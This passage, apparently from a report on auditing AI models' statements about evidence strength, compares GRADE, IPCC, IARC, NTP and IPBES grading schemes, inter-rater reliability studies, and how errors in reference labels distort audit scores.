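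The 195 member governments also meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Authors may then make small changes to the chapters to match the summary. The authors still make the scientific judgement, but the wording that a label applies to may be negotiated.

The chapter must include what Mastrandrea and colleagues call a "traceable account" of how its authors judged the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the degree of agreement. The account can also state their standards of evidence, their assumptions and how they reconciled different lines of evidence. Each finding in the summary ends with references to the relevant chapter sections, so an auditor who doubts a label can look up the reasoning.

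According to Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, confidence statements in practice often rest on expert judgement and not on a process that others could repeat. Mastrandrea, who led the writing of the 2010 guidance, is a co-author. The paper proposes an updated framework for studies that measure what a climate policy achieved after it took effect, with confidence levels based on systematic reviews.

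The lack of systematic reviews is a serious weakness because there is so much research. Skea and colleagues note that scientists now publish about as many climate studies each year as the IPCC assessed in its first four rounds combined. Assessment authors cannot read them all, and most reviews of real-world climate evidence don't follow search rules set in advance, so two teams might disagree about a confidence label because they read different studies.

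In an earlier paper, *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, Miersch and Minx proposed using GRADE itself in climate assessment. They argue that assessments of climate solutions often fall well short of the standards in health research. The case for using GRADE is strongest for policies such as carbon taxes, where researchers can compare places or periods with and without the policy, much as they would compare patients with and without a treatment. The case is weaker for climate sensitivity, because GRADE has no obvious starting level for combined evidence from cloud physics, thermometer records and ancient climates. Experts would still have to judge how these lines of evidence fit together.

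### How IARC classifies agents

IARC assesses whether an "agent" can cause cancer in humans. An agent may be a chemical, a virus, a kind of radiation or an occupation, such as working as a painter. The agency's experts consider studies of cancer in people, studies of cancer in laboratory animals, and mechanistic evidence about how the agent might cause cancer, for example by damaging DNA.

They judge each of these separately. Evidence from human studies is "sufficient" if it establishes that the agent causes cancer and the experts can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. Confounding made coffee, for example, look like a cause of pancreatic cancer when the real cause was smoking. Human evidence is "limited" if a causal explanation is credible but the experts can't rule out chance, bias or confounding, and "inadequate" if the studies don't allow a conclusion either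 way.

The experts then combine the judgements and place the agent in one of four groups:

- Group 1: carcinogenic to humans
- Group 2A: probably carcinogenic to humans
- Group 2B: possibly carcinogenic to humans
- Group 3: not classifiable as to its carcinogenicity to humans

Sufficient evidence from human studies puts an agent in Group 1. Without it, the group depends on a table of combinations of evidence. *Revised Preamble for the IARC Monographs* (Schubauer-Berigan, 2019) reproduces part of this table. Suppose good experiments show that a new solvent causes tumours in rats and mice, but there are no useful studies of cancer in people. With only weak mechanistic evidence, the solvent goes in Group 2B. Strong evidence that it has the characteristic effects of carcinogens in human cells would move it to Group 2A, and strong evidence of those effects in exposed people would move it to Group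 1. Strong evidence that the animal tumours arise through a process that does not operate in humans would move it to Group 3.

The solvent can therefore be placed in any of the four groups before anyone has compared cancer rates in exposed and unexposed people. IARC's rules are more explicit than the IPCC's because they specify which combinations of evidence lead to which group. The experts use judgement earlier, when they decide whether a set of studies is "sufficient" or only "limited".

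IARC invites independent scientists to classify cancer hazards. Before the meeting, they and IARC staff search for studies, screen them and assess their quality. At the meeting, subgroups judge each kind of evidence, and the whole working group then decides the classification, aiming for consensus but not necessarily unanimity. The group publishes its reasoning in a monograph.

### Hazard is not risk

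IARC distinguishes a cancer hazard, an agent capable of causing cancer, from a cancer risk, the probability of cancer at a given level of exposure. Its groups grade how strong the evidence is that an agent is a hazard, not how many cancers it causes or how much of it is dangerous.

IARC puts both processed meat and tobacco smoke in Group 1 because its experts were convinced that each can cause cancer, although smoking is far more dangerous. If a model's answer includes the claim "there is strong evidence that processed meat causes bowel cancer", that claim describes the evidence correctly. A further claim that eating bacon is therefore as dangerous as smoking would be a separate error about the size of the risk, and auditors can't use the IARC group to score it.

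The order of the groups can mislead in the same way. An agent may be in Group 2B only because researchers have studied it less, and it might turn out to be more potent than one in Group 1. The words "probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning either.

Group 3 includes agents that hardly anyone has studied as well as agents whose evidence does not fit any other group. IARC does not mean it as a declaration of safety, but auditors could easily mistake it for one. In 2019, IARC removed Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic to humans". The remaining groups can serve as grades for the claim that an agent causes cancer, but not for the claim that it is harmless. GRADE raters, in contrast, can have high certainty that a treatment makes little or no difference.

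### GRADE in environmental health

Researchers who study pollution and chemicals in the home or workplace also want to grade their evidence, but Core GRADE suits them badly because almost all their human studies are observational. The evidence would start at low certainty even if many large, careful studies agreed.

Several groups have therefore changed the starting point. The US National Toxicology Program, which assesses the health hazards of chemicals, sets it by counting how many of four features a study has: exposure controlled by the researchers, exposure that came before the outcome, outcomes recorded for individuals, and a suitable comparison group. A study with all four starts at high, one with three at moderate and one with two at low. A well-designed study that follows exposed and unexposed people over time has every feature except controlled exposure, so it starts at moderate.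 Observational human studies also start at moderate in the Navigation Guide, another adaptation for environmental health.

The GRADE Working Group instead lets raters start non-randomised evidence at a high rating if they use a detailed tool that compares each study with an ideal trial. Raters then usually lower the rating, often by two levels, because hidden differences between exposed and unexposed people remain a problem. The final rating is commonly the same as under Core GRADE, but an unusually convincing study can more easily keep a higher one.

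The same studies of a pollutant could start at low, moderate or high, depending on the method. Critics can fairly object that a higher starting point makes the evidence look better without any new data. The adapters answer that "low" would be misleading for a harm that no trial will ever test, because readers might wait for better evidence that cannot come. The disagreement is partly about how useful the scale should be within one field. Because the starting points differ, "moderate" for a pollutant and "moderate" for a drug may not reflect equally strong support.

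The National Toxicology Program's experts also combine human and animal evidence to judge whether a substance is a "known", "presumed" or "suspected" hazard. Like an IARC group, this judgment does not indicate how large the danger is.

### Biodiversity assessment

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does for biodiversity much of what the IPCC does for climate. Its authors also judge evidence and agreement, but they use four named categories:

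- *Well established*: there is a comprehensive synthesis, or several independent studies agree.
- *Established but incomplete*: studies generally agree, but there are few of them or they address the question imprecisely.
- *Unresolved*: several independent studies exist, but their conclusions conflict.
- *Inconclusive*: evidence is limited, and there are major gaps in knowledge.

The last two categories are useful to an auditor because they separate disputed claims from barely studied ones. A model should tell users that scientists disagree about an unresolved claim and that there is little research on an inconclusive one. "Low confidence" can cover both cases. In an IPCC map of regional climate changes, Allan and colleagues use a filled dot for low confidence due to limited agreement and an empty dot for low confidence due to limited evidence. A dataset that records only the words "low confidence"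 loses this distinction.

### Comparing the frameworks

The frameworks also give different meanings to similar words. In a GRADE review, "probably" means moderate certainty. In an IPCC report, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. In an IARC classification, "probably carcinogenic" refers to certain combinations of evidence, without assigning a probability. A model that repeats "probably" from one of these sources without context will mislead many readers about what the experts meant.

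This makes it hard to merge the labels into a single answer key. If GRADE's "high", the IPCC's "high confidence" and IARC's Group 1 were all coded as "strong", the code would refer to an effect's relation to a threshold in the first case, the validity of a finding in the second and the existence of a hazard in the third. ClimateX, the collection of IPCC statements behind the climate test by Lacombe and colleagues, avoids this problem by using only the IPCC's confidence levels.

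| Framework | What is graded | By whom | Scale | Explicit rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE | Certainty that an effect lies in a range or on one side of a threshold | Review authors and guideline panels | High, moderate, low, very low | Starting level by study design; five reasons for rating down and a few for rating up; raters judge how serious each problem is |
| IPCC confidence | Validity of a finding | Chapter author teams | Very low, low, medium, high, very high | Evidence and agreement guide the level, but no formula fixes it; authors must leave a traceable account |
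| IPCC likelihood | Probability of an event or outcome | Chapter author teams | Seven main terms, from exceptionally unlikely to virtually certain | Each term has a numerical range; confidence should normally be high or very high |
| IARC groups | Strength of evidence that an agent can cause cancer in humans | Working groups of independent scientists | 1, 2A, 2B, 3 | A table converts combinations of human, animal and mechanistic evidence into groups; experts judge each kind of evidence |
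| GRADE as adapted by the National Toxicology Program | Confidence that an exposure is linked to a health effect, followed by a hazard verdict | The programme's scientists | High, moderate, low, very low; then known, presumed or suspected hazard, among other verdicts | Four design features set the starting level; raters then move it down or up |
| IPBES | Support for a finding about nature or its benefits to people | Chapter author teams | Well established, established but incomplete, unresolved, inconclusive | Evidence and agreement determine the category; authors judge both |

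## How far experts agree on a grade

GRADE leaves raters to judge how serious each problem with the evidence is, so two careful people can read the same trials and assign different grades. How often this happens matters to an auditor, because a mismatch between a model's answer and a label may reflect one rater's judgment rather than a mistake by the model.

### One rater or several

In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013), 25 people graded the evidence on 16 outcomes. Ten were students of health research methods and 15 were members of the GRADE Working Group. After two training exercises, each person graded the evidence by general impression and then again with GRADE. The researchers measured reliability, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between bodies of evidence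 rather than differences between raters.

Reliability between two raters who went by their general impression was 0.31 among the students and 0.27 among the Working Group members. With GRADE, it was 0.66 and 0.72. The Working Group members were no more consistent than the students until they used GRADE, so the procedure seems to matter more than expertise. But everyone gave their general impression first, so some of the gain may come from looking at the evidence a second time.

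Reliability rose further with more raters, to between 0.74 and 0.80 for three and between 0.79 and 0.84 for four. These numbers fit the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the reliability of the average of n ratings, Rₙ, from the reliability of a single rating, R₁:

Rₙ = nR₁ / (1 + (n − 1)R₁)

The headline figures of 0.66 and 0.72 seem to describe the reliability of the average of two people's grades (R₂). If so, the reliability of one person's grade (R₁) is a good deal lower, at 0.49 and 0.56 respectively. *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments* (Meader, King and colleagues, 2014) supports this reading, because it describes the agreement between two individuals in this study as moderate, its term for values from 0.41 to 0.60.

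Mustafa's raters also worked in random pairs to agree on a joint grade, and this did not improve reliability. But pairs did better than individuals in a later trial, *CHIMERAS showed better inter-rater reliability and inter-consensus reliability than GRADE*, in which Wu, Chung and colleagues asked trained raters to grade the evidence in 100 Cochrane reviews. Reliability was 0.38 for individuals and 0.52 for pairs who had reached a consensus. Averaging two independent ratings would have raised it from 0.38 to about 0.55 by the Spearman–Brown formula, so the discussion seems to add nothing to the benefit of a second rater.

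Wu and colleagues ran the trial to test their own rival tool, CHIMERAS, so they had an interest in the outcome. CHIMERAS had a reliability of 0.54 for individual raters and 0.78 for pairs. Raters using GRADE put 77% of the reviews in the two lowest levels, while those using CHIMERAS put 10% there. Reliability figures would not show whether a scale is far too generous or far too harsh, because raters can agree well on either kind.

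### Where raters disagree

In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) measured agreement on each GRADE domain except publication bias. Two experienced reviewers independently graded three large systematic reviews from the team's own research centre, for a total of 111 assessments. The team could not calculate kappa where at least one reviewer gave the same answer every time, so they reported the percentage of matching answers instead.

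| | Treatments for bronchiolitis | Treatments for rotator cuff tears | Pain relief after hip fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | κ = 0.41 | 33% match | κ = 0.06 |
| Inconsistency | κ = 0.84 | κ = 0.37 | κ = 0.79 |
| Indirectness | 41% match | 100% match | 100% match |
| Imprecision | κ = 0.18 | κ = 0.19 | κ = 0.21 |
| Overall grade | κ = 0.44 | 58% match | κ = 0.18 |

These reviewers had all read the guidance and worked in the reviews' subject area, but they still agreed only slightly to moderately on the overall grade. This was partly because they interpreted the lowest grades differently. Some thought that any evidence, even one study, deserved "low", and reserved "very low" for questions with no evidence.

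The experts' agreement was most consistently poor on imprecision, where kappa never rose above 0.21. Hartling and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of choosing a decision threshold and an optimal information size, and to outcomes whose results had not been pooled, which left no single confidence interval to inspect.

Inconsistency had the highest kappas because the reviewers relied heavily on I². As a rough guide, they called results inconsistent when I² was above 50% and consistent when it was below 20%. Core GRADE now warns against relying on I² in this way, and two reviewers who do so will make the same mistakes.

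Meader and colleagues got almost perfect agreement on imprecision, unlike Hartling, but their reviewers did not have to choose a clinical threshold. Pairs of reviewers, drawn from a group of seven, answered a checklist about 29 meta-analyses, with questions on matters such as the sample size and whether the interval was compatible with both benefit and harm. People can apparently agree on what an interval contains and still disagree about whether it matters. Agreement was worse than chance on two checklist items about indirectness, which covered whether the patients and treatments in the trials suited the question.

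### Two procedures for the same evidence

Some disagreement comes from the choice of procedure. Reviewers can grade a network meta-analysis of many treatments with the GRADE Working Group's method or with CINeMA (Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis). CINeMA covers similar problems and uses the same four levels, but a web application automates much of the grading.

Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis*, compared the two on four networks with 13 assessors. Three or four people applied each procedure to each network. Minozzi, Cinquini and Del Giovane (2024), in *Comparison between CINeMA and GRADE to assess the certainty of evidence*, give the figures for every network:

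| Network | Agreement among GRADE raters | Agreement among CINeMA raters | Agreement between the two procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures | 0.49 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Weight loss | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Stroke | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

These figures are values of Gwet's AC, which is less affected than kappa when raters use one label far more than the others and is often higher, so they cannot safely be compared with Hartling's. They are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for GRADE on the seizure network runs from 0.23 to 0.76.

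The perfect score in the last column compares the median rating from each group, and there was still plenty of disagreement within the groups. The 0.02 is more surprising, because one would expect software to make people agree. Stroke was the most complicated network, with 15 treatments. In *An exploratory descriptive survey on the use of GRADE and CINeMA*, Battain, Lamiani and colleagues (2026) asked the same 13 assessors about their experience. The assessors found GRADE transparent but slow and open to subjective judgement. They found CINeMA quick, but some were unsure how to interpret its output, and only two had used it before. That may explain part of the result. Berkman, Lohr and colleagues had already tested a US health agency's grading guidance on two reviews. In *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence varies with the complexity*, they reported that reliability depended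 on how complex the evidence was.

Noori, Sadeghirad and colleagues (2024) applied both GRADE and CINeMA to one network meta-analysis of opioids for chronic pain in *The GRADE Working Group and CINeMA approaches provided inconsistent certainty of evidence*. The grades differed for 36 of 105 comparisons on pain relief and 11 of 66 on physical functioning, always by one level. One cause was that the researchers used a different threshold for imprecision under each approach. For example, buprenorphine patches reduced pain by 0.71 centimetres on a ten-centimetre scale, with an interval from 0.40 to 1.00. Under GRADE, the researchers rated this evidence down for imprecision because the interval included 0.5 centimetres, half of the minimal important difference. Under CINeMA, they did not rate it down because the interval excluded zero.

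A model that matched every GRADE grade on pain relief would score only 66% against the CINeMA grades. It would appear to overclaim on 26 comparisons and underclaim on 10.

### Study raters and published grades

The conditions in most of these studies favour agreement, because the raters receive the same training and grade the same evidence under the same version of the rules. Minozzi and colleagues also gave their assessors the original reviewers' judgements on risk of bias and indirectness, and fixed the minimal important difference for each network in advance. The assessors therefore could not disagree about that threshold, which is one of the main sources of disagreement between raters.

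An auditor would mostly use grades that other people had assigned. Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, collected 13,440 grades from 2,252 Cochrane reviews to train software to predict them. The reviews date from 2002 to 2020, and many teams wrote them, each choosing its own thresholds and following the guidance current at the time. Usually only one team grades a given question, so the collection cannot show how often another team would have chosen a different grade. Šuster and colleagues describe agreement among human raters of Cochrane reviews as fair to substantial, depending partly on experience.

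However, review teams often grade in duplicate and resolve disagreements, as Noori and colleagues did for their GRADE ratings, so a published grade may well be more reliable than one person's. It is hard to say how far this offsets the differences between teams.

Reviewers outside Cochrane can apply GRADE much more loosely. *Use of GRADE in Dentistry Systematic Reviews* examined 200 reviews, of which 36% used GRADE. Of those, 51% used it appropriately at the review level and only 30% at the outcome level. Yarar, Addis and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, gave one GRADE rating to each of 42 whole reviews, although GRADE is meant for single outcomes. A dataset built by searching for the word "GRADE" would include these ratings along with the proper ones.

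Some reviewers do not trust published grades enough to reuse them. *Evidence Mapping, Certainty Appraisal, and Acupoint Prescription Pattern Mining of Acupuncture*, an overview of reviews on swallowing problems after stroke, discards the original ratings because the reviews may have differed in how complete and how strict they were. Two of its authors regraded every outcome by one set of criteria. An auditor could do the same for a few hundred claims, though Šuster and colleagues cite a median of 30 minutes per outcome for experienced reviewers.

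### How IPCC authors read their own terms

Kause and colleagues surveyed scientists who were contributing to the IPCC's sixth round of assessments. In 2018, 346 of them opened the survey, though many skipped questions. In one task, they chose a confidence level for a given combination of evidence and agreement. Their answers rose with both, in line with the guidance. Under the guidance, authors should report only the evidence and agreement when both are low, but only 12% declined to give a confidence level in that case.

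In another task, the experts gave the range of probabilities they thought a phrase expressed. Kause and colleagues counted a range as correct if it fell within the official range.

| Phrase | Ranges inside the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

This test is strict, because an expert who wrote 60–80% for "likely" would fail it even though most of that range lies within the official 66–100%. The drop between high and medium confidence is harder to excuse. The guidance treats confidence and probability as separate, but the experts moved their estimates towards 50% when the phrase included "medium confidence".

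Reported use of the guidance also varies by field. Among physical scientists, 81% said they followed it always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers, but only 16 physical scientists answered. If the difference is real, labels on the physics of climate may match the official definitions more closely than labels on policy. *Confident, likely, or both*, which draws on interviews with IPCC authors, also describes persistent confusion about how the scales fit together.

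Neither study had independent teams grade the same climate findings from the same literature, which would be the counterpart of Mustafa's experiment. The survey can't replace that experiment, because two authors might interpret "medium confidence" identically and still disagree about whether a finding deserves it, or choose the same label while understanding it differently. These studies therefore don't give auditors a reliability figure for IPCC labels.

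### When 92% agreement means little

Raw agreement can make experts look far more consistent than they are. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026) describes a test in which three experts read each of 24 papers on whether a virus related to one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. They answered multiple-choice questions about each paper, such as whether it met a given criterion for showing that a microbe causes cancer. They reached "consensus" on 310 of 336 questions, or 92%. But Krippendorff's alpha, which extends the idea of kappa to more than two raters, was only 0.34, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

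Part of the gap comes from defining consensus as at least two of the three experts giving the same answer. On a question with two options, this always happens.

The rest of the gap depends on how often experts use each option. Suppose three people answer questions with three options without reading the papers, and each independently picks "uncertain" 80% of the time and the other two options 10% of the time each. The probability that they give three different answers is 6 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 4.8%. At least two of them would therefore agree on 95% of the questions, which counts as "consensus", but their alpha would be about zero.

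The researchers set alpha aside because, with only three or four raters, a single differing answer changed it so much. They designed their own scores and tested whether adding a model to the group of experts lowered the group's agreement. By these scores, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano were statistically indistinguishable from the experts. This test is easier to pass when the experts often disagree or when one answer is very common.

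Grades are also unevenly distributed. Only 11% of the reviews in Wu's GRADE group received a grade of "high", as did 7% of the dentistry reviews that used GRADE. A model can match many of these labels without distinguishing strong evidence from weak, so an audit needs to report both a chance-corrected score and how often each label occurs.

### What wrong labels do to an audit score

Errors in the reference labels lower a good model's score by an amount we can calculate. Suppose that the model gives the right grade with probability a, that the label is right with probability r, and that their errors are independent. Suppose also that there are k levels and that an error is equally likely to fall on any of the k − 1 wrong ones.

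The model matches the label if both are right, which happens with probability ar. It also matches if both are wrong and have landed on the same wrong level. Both are wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − r), and in one such case out of k − 1 the levels coincide. So:

measured accuracy = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)/(k − 1)

GRADE has four levels, so each wrong label could be any of three. Suppose 80% of the labels are right, and the AI's errors are independent of the labelers' errors and spread evenly across the three wrong levels. An AI with true accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a)/3, or about 0.067 + 0.733a. The table also includes the case in which only 70% of the labels are right.

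| True accuracy of the model | Measured, if 80% of labels are right | Measured, if 70% of labels are right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 51% | 46% |
| 80% | 65% | 58% |
| 90% | 73% | 64% |
| 100% | 80% | 70% |

In the middle column, a perfect model would fail a fifth of the test, and an auditor might report those failures as overclaiming or underclaiming. The noise also shrinks a true gap of ten points between models to 7.3, which takes nearly twice as many test items to detect.

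The figure of 80% is not pessimistic. Under the same assumptions, two raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on 65% of claims, which gives a kappa of (0.653 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.54, close to the single-rater reliability implied by Mustafa's study. Wu's 0.38 would correspond to labels that are right about 71% of the time. These conversions are rough because the reliability coefficients in both studies, unlike this kappa, give more weight to large disagreements than to small ones.

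An auditor who knew r could reverse the formula and recover the true accuracy, but only if the model's errors were independent of the labels' errors. They may not be, because Cochrane reviews are online and a model may have learned the published grades in training, mistakes included. It may also rely on the same shortcuts as the raters, such as reading inconsistency straight from I². If 80% of the labels are right, a model that copies every label is right 80% of the time but scores 100%, whereas an equally accurate model with independent errors scores 65%. A perfect model would score 80%, so any higher score is a sign of shared errors, unless it is luck. Lower scores are ambiguous. A score of 75% could come from a model that is right 93% of the time with independent errors, or from a weaker model that shares some of the labels' mistakes.

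Raters who choose the wrong grade are usually off by one level, and at the ends of the scale they can be wrong in only one direction. If the evidence deserves "high", any wrong grade must be lower, so a model that correctly says "high" will seem to overclaim. If it deserves "very low", any wrong grade must be higher, and a correct model will seem to underclaim. An auditor who checks only strongly supported claims could therefore report overclaiming that is caused by errors in the reference grades.

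The formula also assumes that each claim has one right grade, which fails when two panels choose different thresholds. Recording the threshold with the label will remove that kind of disagreement, even though more careful rating would not.

### Making the key more reliable

One remedy is to use more raters. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of three raters will choose the right grade for about 90% of claims, and all three will choose different grades for about 7%. The raters should work separately, since discussion did not help in Mustafa's study and raters who talk first no longer make independent errors. Even then, raters from the same course or research group may make the same errors, which a majority vote cannot correct.

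Auditors can also give partial credit for near misses. With four levels, a linear scheme gives a model full marks for the exact grade, two thirds for an adjacent one, one third for a grade two levels away and nothing for confusing "high" with "very low". Partial credit fits the findings of Noori and colleagues, whose two procedures never differed by more than one level. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* similarly scores answers on rating scales by the distance between them.

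Counting an adjacent grade as fully correct would be too lenient. A model that answered "low" to everything would be within one level of "very low", "low" and "moderate", so it would score 89% on Wu's GRADE ratings, where 11% were "high". Even partial credit for adjacent grades needs a correction for chance.

Keeping every rater's grade is better still. If three of five raters say "moderate" and two say "low", the key can record 60% and 40%. An auditor can then ask the model for a probability for each grade and measure how far those probabilities are from the raters' split. Alternatively, the auditor can give an answer of "low" more credit here than on a claim that all five raters called "moderate". Claims on which the raters split evenly are poor evidence that a model has overclaimed, and the auditor can set them aside or weight them less. Published reviews usually give only the final grade,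 so an auditor who wants the split has to recruit and pay raters.

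## Whether grades predict what later studies find

Adding raters makes grades more consistent, but five raters who agree on "high" can all be wrong about how far to trust an estimate. Checking their grade directly would require knowing the treatment's true effect, meaning the effect that a study with unlimited participants would find. Nobody knows the true effect, so researchers instead check whether the estimate stayed roughly the same when later trials came in.

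### Early trials against the full set

*Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015) used 50 bodies of evidence from 37 Cochrane reports. Each had more than eight randomised trials, and the Cochrane authors had rated all 50 as high certainty. An investigator pooled only the earliest trials in each, such as the first four or the first six, to produce 160 partial bodies of evidence. Thirteen professional reviewers graded these, two to each, without knowing the results of the full set. They used the American version of GRADE, in which the lowest level is "insufficient" instead of "very low".

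An early estimate counted as stable if it agreed with the estimate from the full set in statistical significance and approximate size. The researchers tried three definitions that differed in how close the sizes had to be. They compared the results with a survey in which 208 producers and users of systematic reviews had said how often they expected estimates at each grade to remain stable.

The survey respondents expected at least 86% of high-grade estimates to be stable. Under the strictest definition of stability, 12 of 17 (71%) were stable, and under the other two definitions, 13 (76%) were. Respondents expected no more than 33% of the lowest-grade estimates to be stable, but 13 of 24 (54%) were. Only the moderate grade matched expectations under every definition. The concordance index for how well grades distinguished stable estimates from unstable ones was between 0.56 and 0.58, little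 better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The shortfall in the top grade is less alarming than it looks, because it amounts to about three bodies of evidence. If the true rate of stable estimates were 86%, 12 or fewer out of 17 would be stable about 8% of the time by chance.

The surplus at the bottom has at least two explanations. Evans, Gartlehner and colleagues, in *The predictive validity of GRADE for the stability of effect estimates was low*, think the reviewers' grades were generally too low. The study's design gives this some support, because the investigator aimed for about 40 partial bodies of evidence at each level and the reviewers graded only 17 as "high".

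But the 54% probably overstates how often weak evidence holds up in general, because every partial body of evidence came from a question that trials eventually settled with high certainty. Suppose two small trials find a striking benefit and the next six contradict each other. Reviewers would be unlikely to rate that evidence as high, so it would probably not have entered the sample. The 54% is also inflated because the full set contains the early trials, which builds in some agreement. Because the material was sound from the start, the partial sets must have differed mainly in how much data they contained, so the study tests ratings for imprecision better than ratings for bias.

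Gartlehner and colleagues treated Cochrane's final grades as correct, but those grades may have been too high. *Increased risks of false-positive or false-negative findings are common in outcomes graded*, by Nussbaumer-Streit, Gartlehner and colleagues, examined 100 randomly chosen Cochrane reviews, each with an outcome rated high. In 38% of them, the trials had not supplied enough data to make a chance finding unlikely. When the team regraded those outcomes, 74% did not deserve "high" under the existing guidance, or about 28 of the original 100. The shortage of data affected 47% of outcomes that measured harms and 12% of those that measured benefits. So if a model rates the evidence on a side effect as moderate and the published grade is high, the model has a fair chance of being right.

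### What happens when Cochrane updates a review

Cochrane updates its reviews as new trials appear, which allows a more natural test. *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence* (Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) compared the original and updated versions of reviews published between 2016 and 2021. The comparison covered grades for 207 pairs and effect sizes for 192. The odds of a rating changing were 2.1 times as high for low or very low ratings as for moderate or high ones (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 4.12).

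The 2.1 describes moves between low and moderate grades, so it doesn't mean that later trials overturn weak findings twice as often as strong ones. It also seems to be little more than the number of upgrades divided by the number of downgrades. Among the reviews with usable effect sizes, 33 moved up and 16 moved down.

If reviewers simply gathered more data, we would expect more upgrades than downgrades. New trials narrow the confidence interval, which removes a reason for rating down even when the estimate stays the same. Consistent with this explanation, the standard errors in the upgraded reviews were 1.46 times as large under the lower grade as under the higher one.

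Djulbegovic and colleagues checked whether the estimates had changed by dividing the odds ratio in one version by the odds ratio in the other, so a result of 1 means no change. The average was 1.02 both where the grade had risen and where it had fallen. They conclude that GRADE does not reliably separate accurate estimates from inaccurate ones and that methods of appraising evidence urgently need refinement.

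These numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. An average can detect a systematic shift, such as weak evidence always exaggerating the benefit, but individual changes in opposite directions cancel out. If five odds ratios double and five halve, the average change is zero. The team also calculated the typical change regardless of direction, which was a factor of 1.12 in the upgraded reviews and 1.21 in the downgraded ones. Because there were only 16 downgraded reviews, the interval around their average change of 1.02 runs from 0.44 to 2.37, so the data are compatible with estimates that more than doubled or more than halved.

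Cochrane reviews also leave out much of the evidence where GRADE might do best. Djulbegovic and colleagues recall that observational studies once suggested hormone replacement therapy cut heart attacks by 40% to 50%, until randomised trials found the opposite. GRADE would have initially rated the evidence from those observational studies as low certainty. Reviews that consist almost entirely of trials contain few such cases, so they can't show how well GRADE works in them.

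### Four points on a line

In 2024, Djulbegovic's group used part of the same collection to measure how often the updated odds ratio fell within 10% of the original. Across 82 pairs of meta-analyses, it did so about 80% of the time for high-certainty evidence, 55% for moderate, 35% for low and 15% for very low. The share fell by 21 percentage points with each step down in certainty (confidence interval 18 to 24), and the decline was almost exactly linear.

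These figures let an auditor turn a grade into a number, but they are less certain than the fit suggests. If the pairs were spread evenly, each grade would have about 20, and a percentage based on 20 pairs can easily be 20 points off. A line drawn through the four percentages treats each of them as exact. Allowing for the sampling error in each would widen the interval for the drop per level to roughly 13 to 29 points, which still indicates a downward trend.

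The results also depend on the margin. With a 10% margin, an odds ratio of 0.80 counts as stable if the update puts it between 0.72 and 0.88. With a 5% margin, the linear trend across grades was less clear, and 53% of high-certainty estimates were stable, compared with 25% of estimates in the three lower grades combined.

Part of the trend comes from how meta-analyses weight trials. Suppose a meta-analysis gives an odds ratio of 0.80, and a new trial then gives 1.20. If the older trials carry 90% of the weight, the pooled result moves to 0.83 and counts as stable. If they carry half the weight, it moves to 0.98 and doesn't. The new trial contradicts the old ones equally in both cases. High-certainty evidence usually comes from larger pools, so new data change its estimates less, whether or not those estimates are right. A larger pool reduces chance error, but not a bias that all the trials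 share. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite earlier research which found that trials without clear double-blinding exaggerated effects by about 13%. If every trial of a treatment has this flaw, every update will reproduce the exaggeration, and the estimate will look stable and therefore "true".

Finally, the 82 pairs include only meta-analyses whose grade stayed the same in the update. A high-certainty estimate that a large new trial contradicted would probably have lost its grade and dropped out of the sample. An auditor can't select claims this way, because nobody knows which of today's grades will stay the same. This restriction may not matter much, though. In *What is the probability that higher vs lower quality of evidence represents*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues analysed 150 pairs, apparently without the restriction, and found a drop of about 20 points per level.

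### Why the results differ

Another 2024 analysis, also of 150 Cochrane reviews updated between 2016 and 2021, counted an estimate as stable if it kept its direction and statistical significance. This change of definition greatly affects the results.

| Original grade | Updated odds ratio within 10% of the original (82 pairs) | Same direction and significance (150 reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| High | about 80% | 93% |
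| Moderate | about 55% | 76% |
| Low | about 35% | 65% |
| Very low | about 15% | 75% |

On the second measure, high certainty differs clearly from the other three grades, which are in no consistent order. The 75% for very low certainty looks odd, but such evidence usually comes from a few small trials. These often give a non-significant result, and one more small trial leaves it non-significant. The result then counts as stable, even though the estimate may have moved a long way and the trials have established very little.

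The same analysis found a clearer pattern when it used the number of limitations reviewers recorded instead of the final grade. The stable share was 93% with no limitations, 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three. The notes behind a grade may therefore be more informative than the grade, so auditors have a reason to keep them.

Gartlehner's concordance index is poor partly because there are only four grades, so many pairs of estimates have the same grade, and each tie counts as half. Even if the stable shares were 80%, 55%, 35% and 15%, and the grades were as common as in Gartlehner's sample, the index would be only 0.70. That makes 0.70 a fairer benchmark than 1 for a four-level scale, but the actual results of 0.56 to 0.58, with upper confidence limits of about 0.67, still fall short of it.

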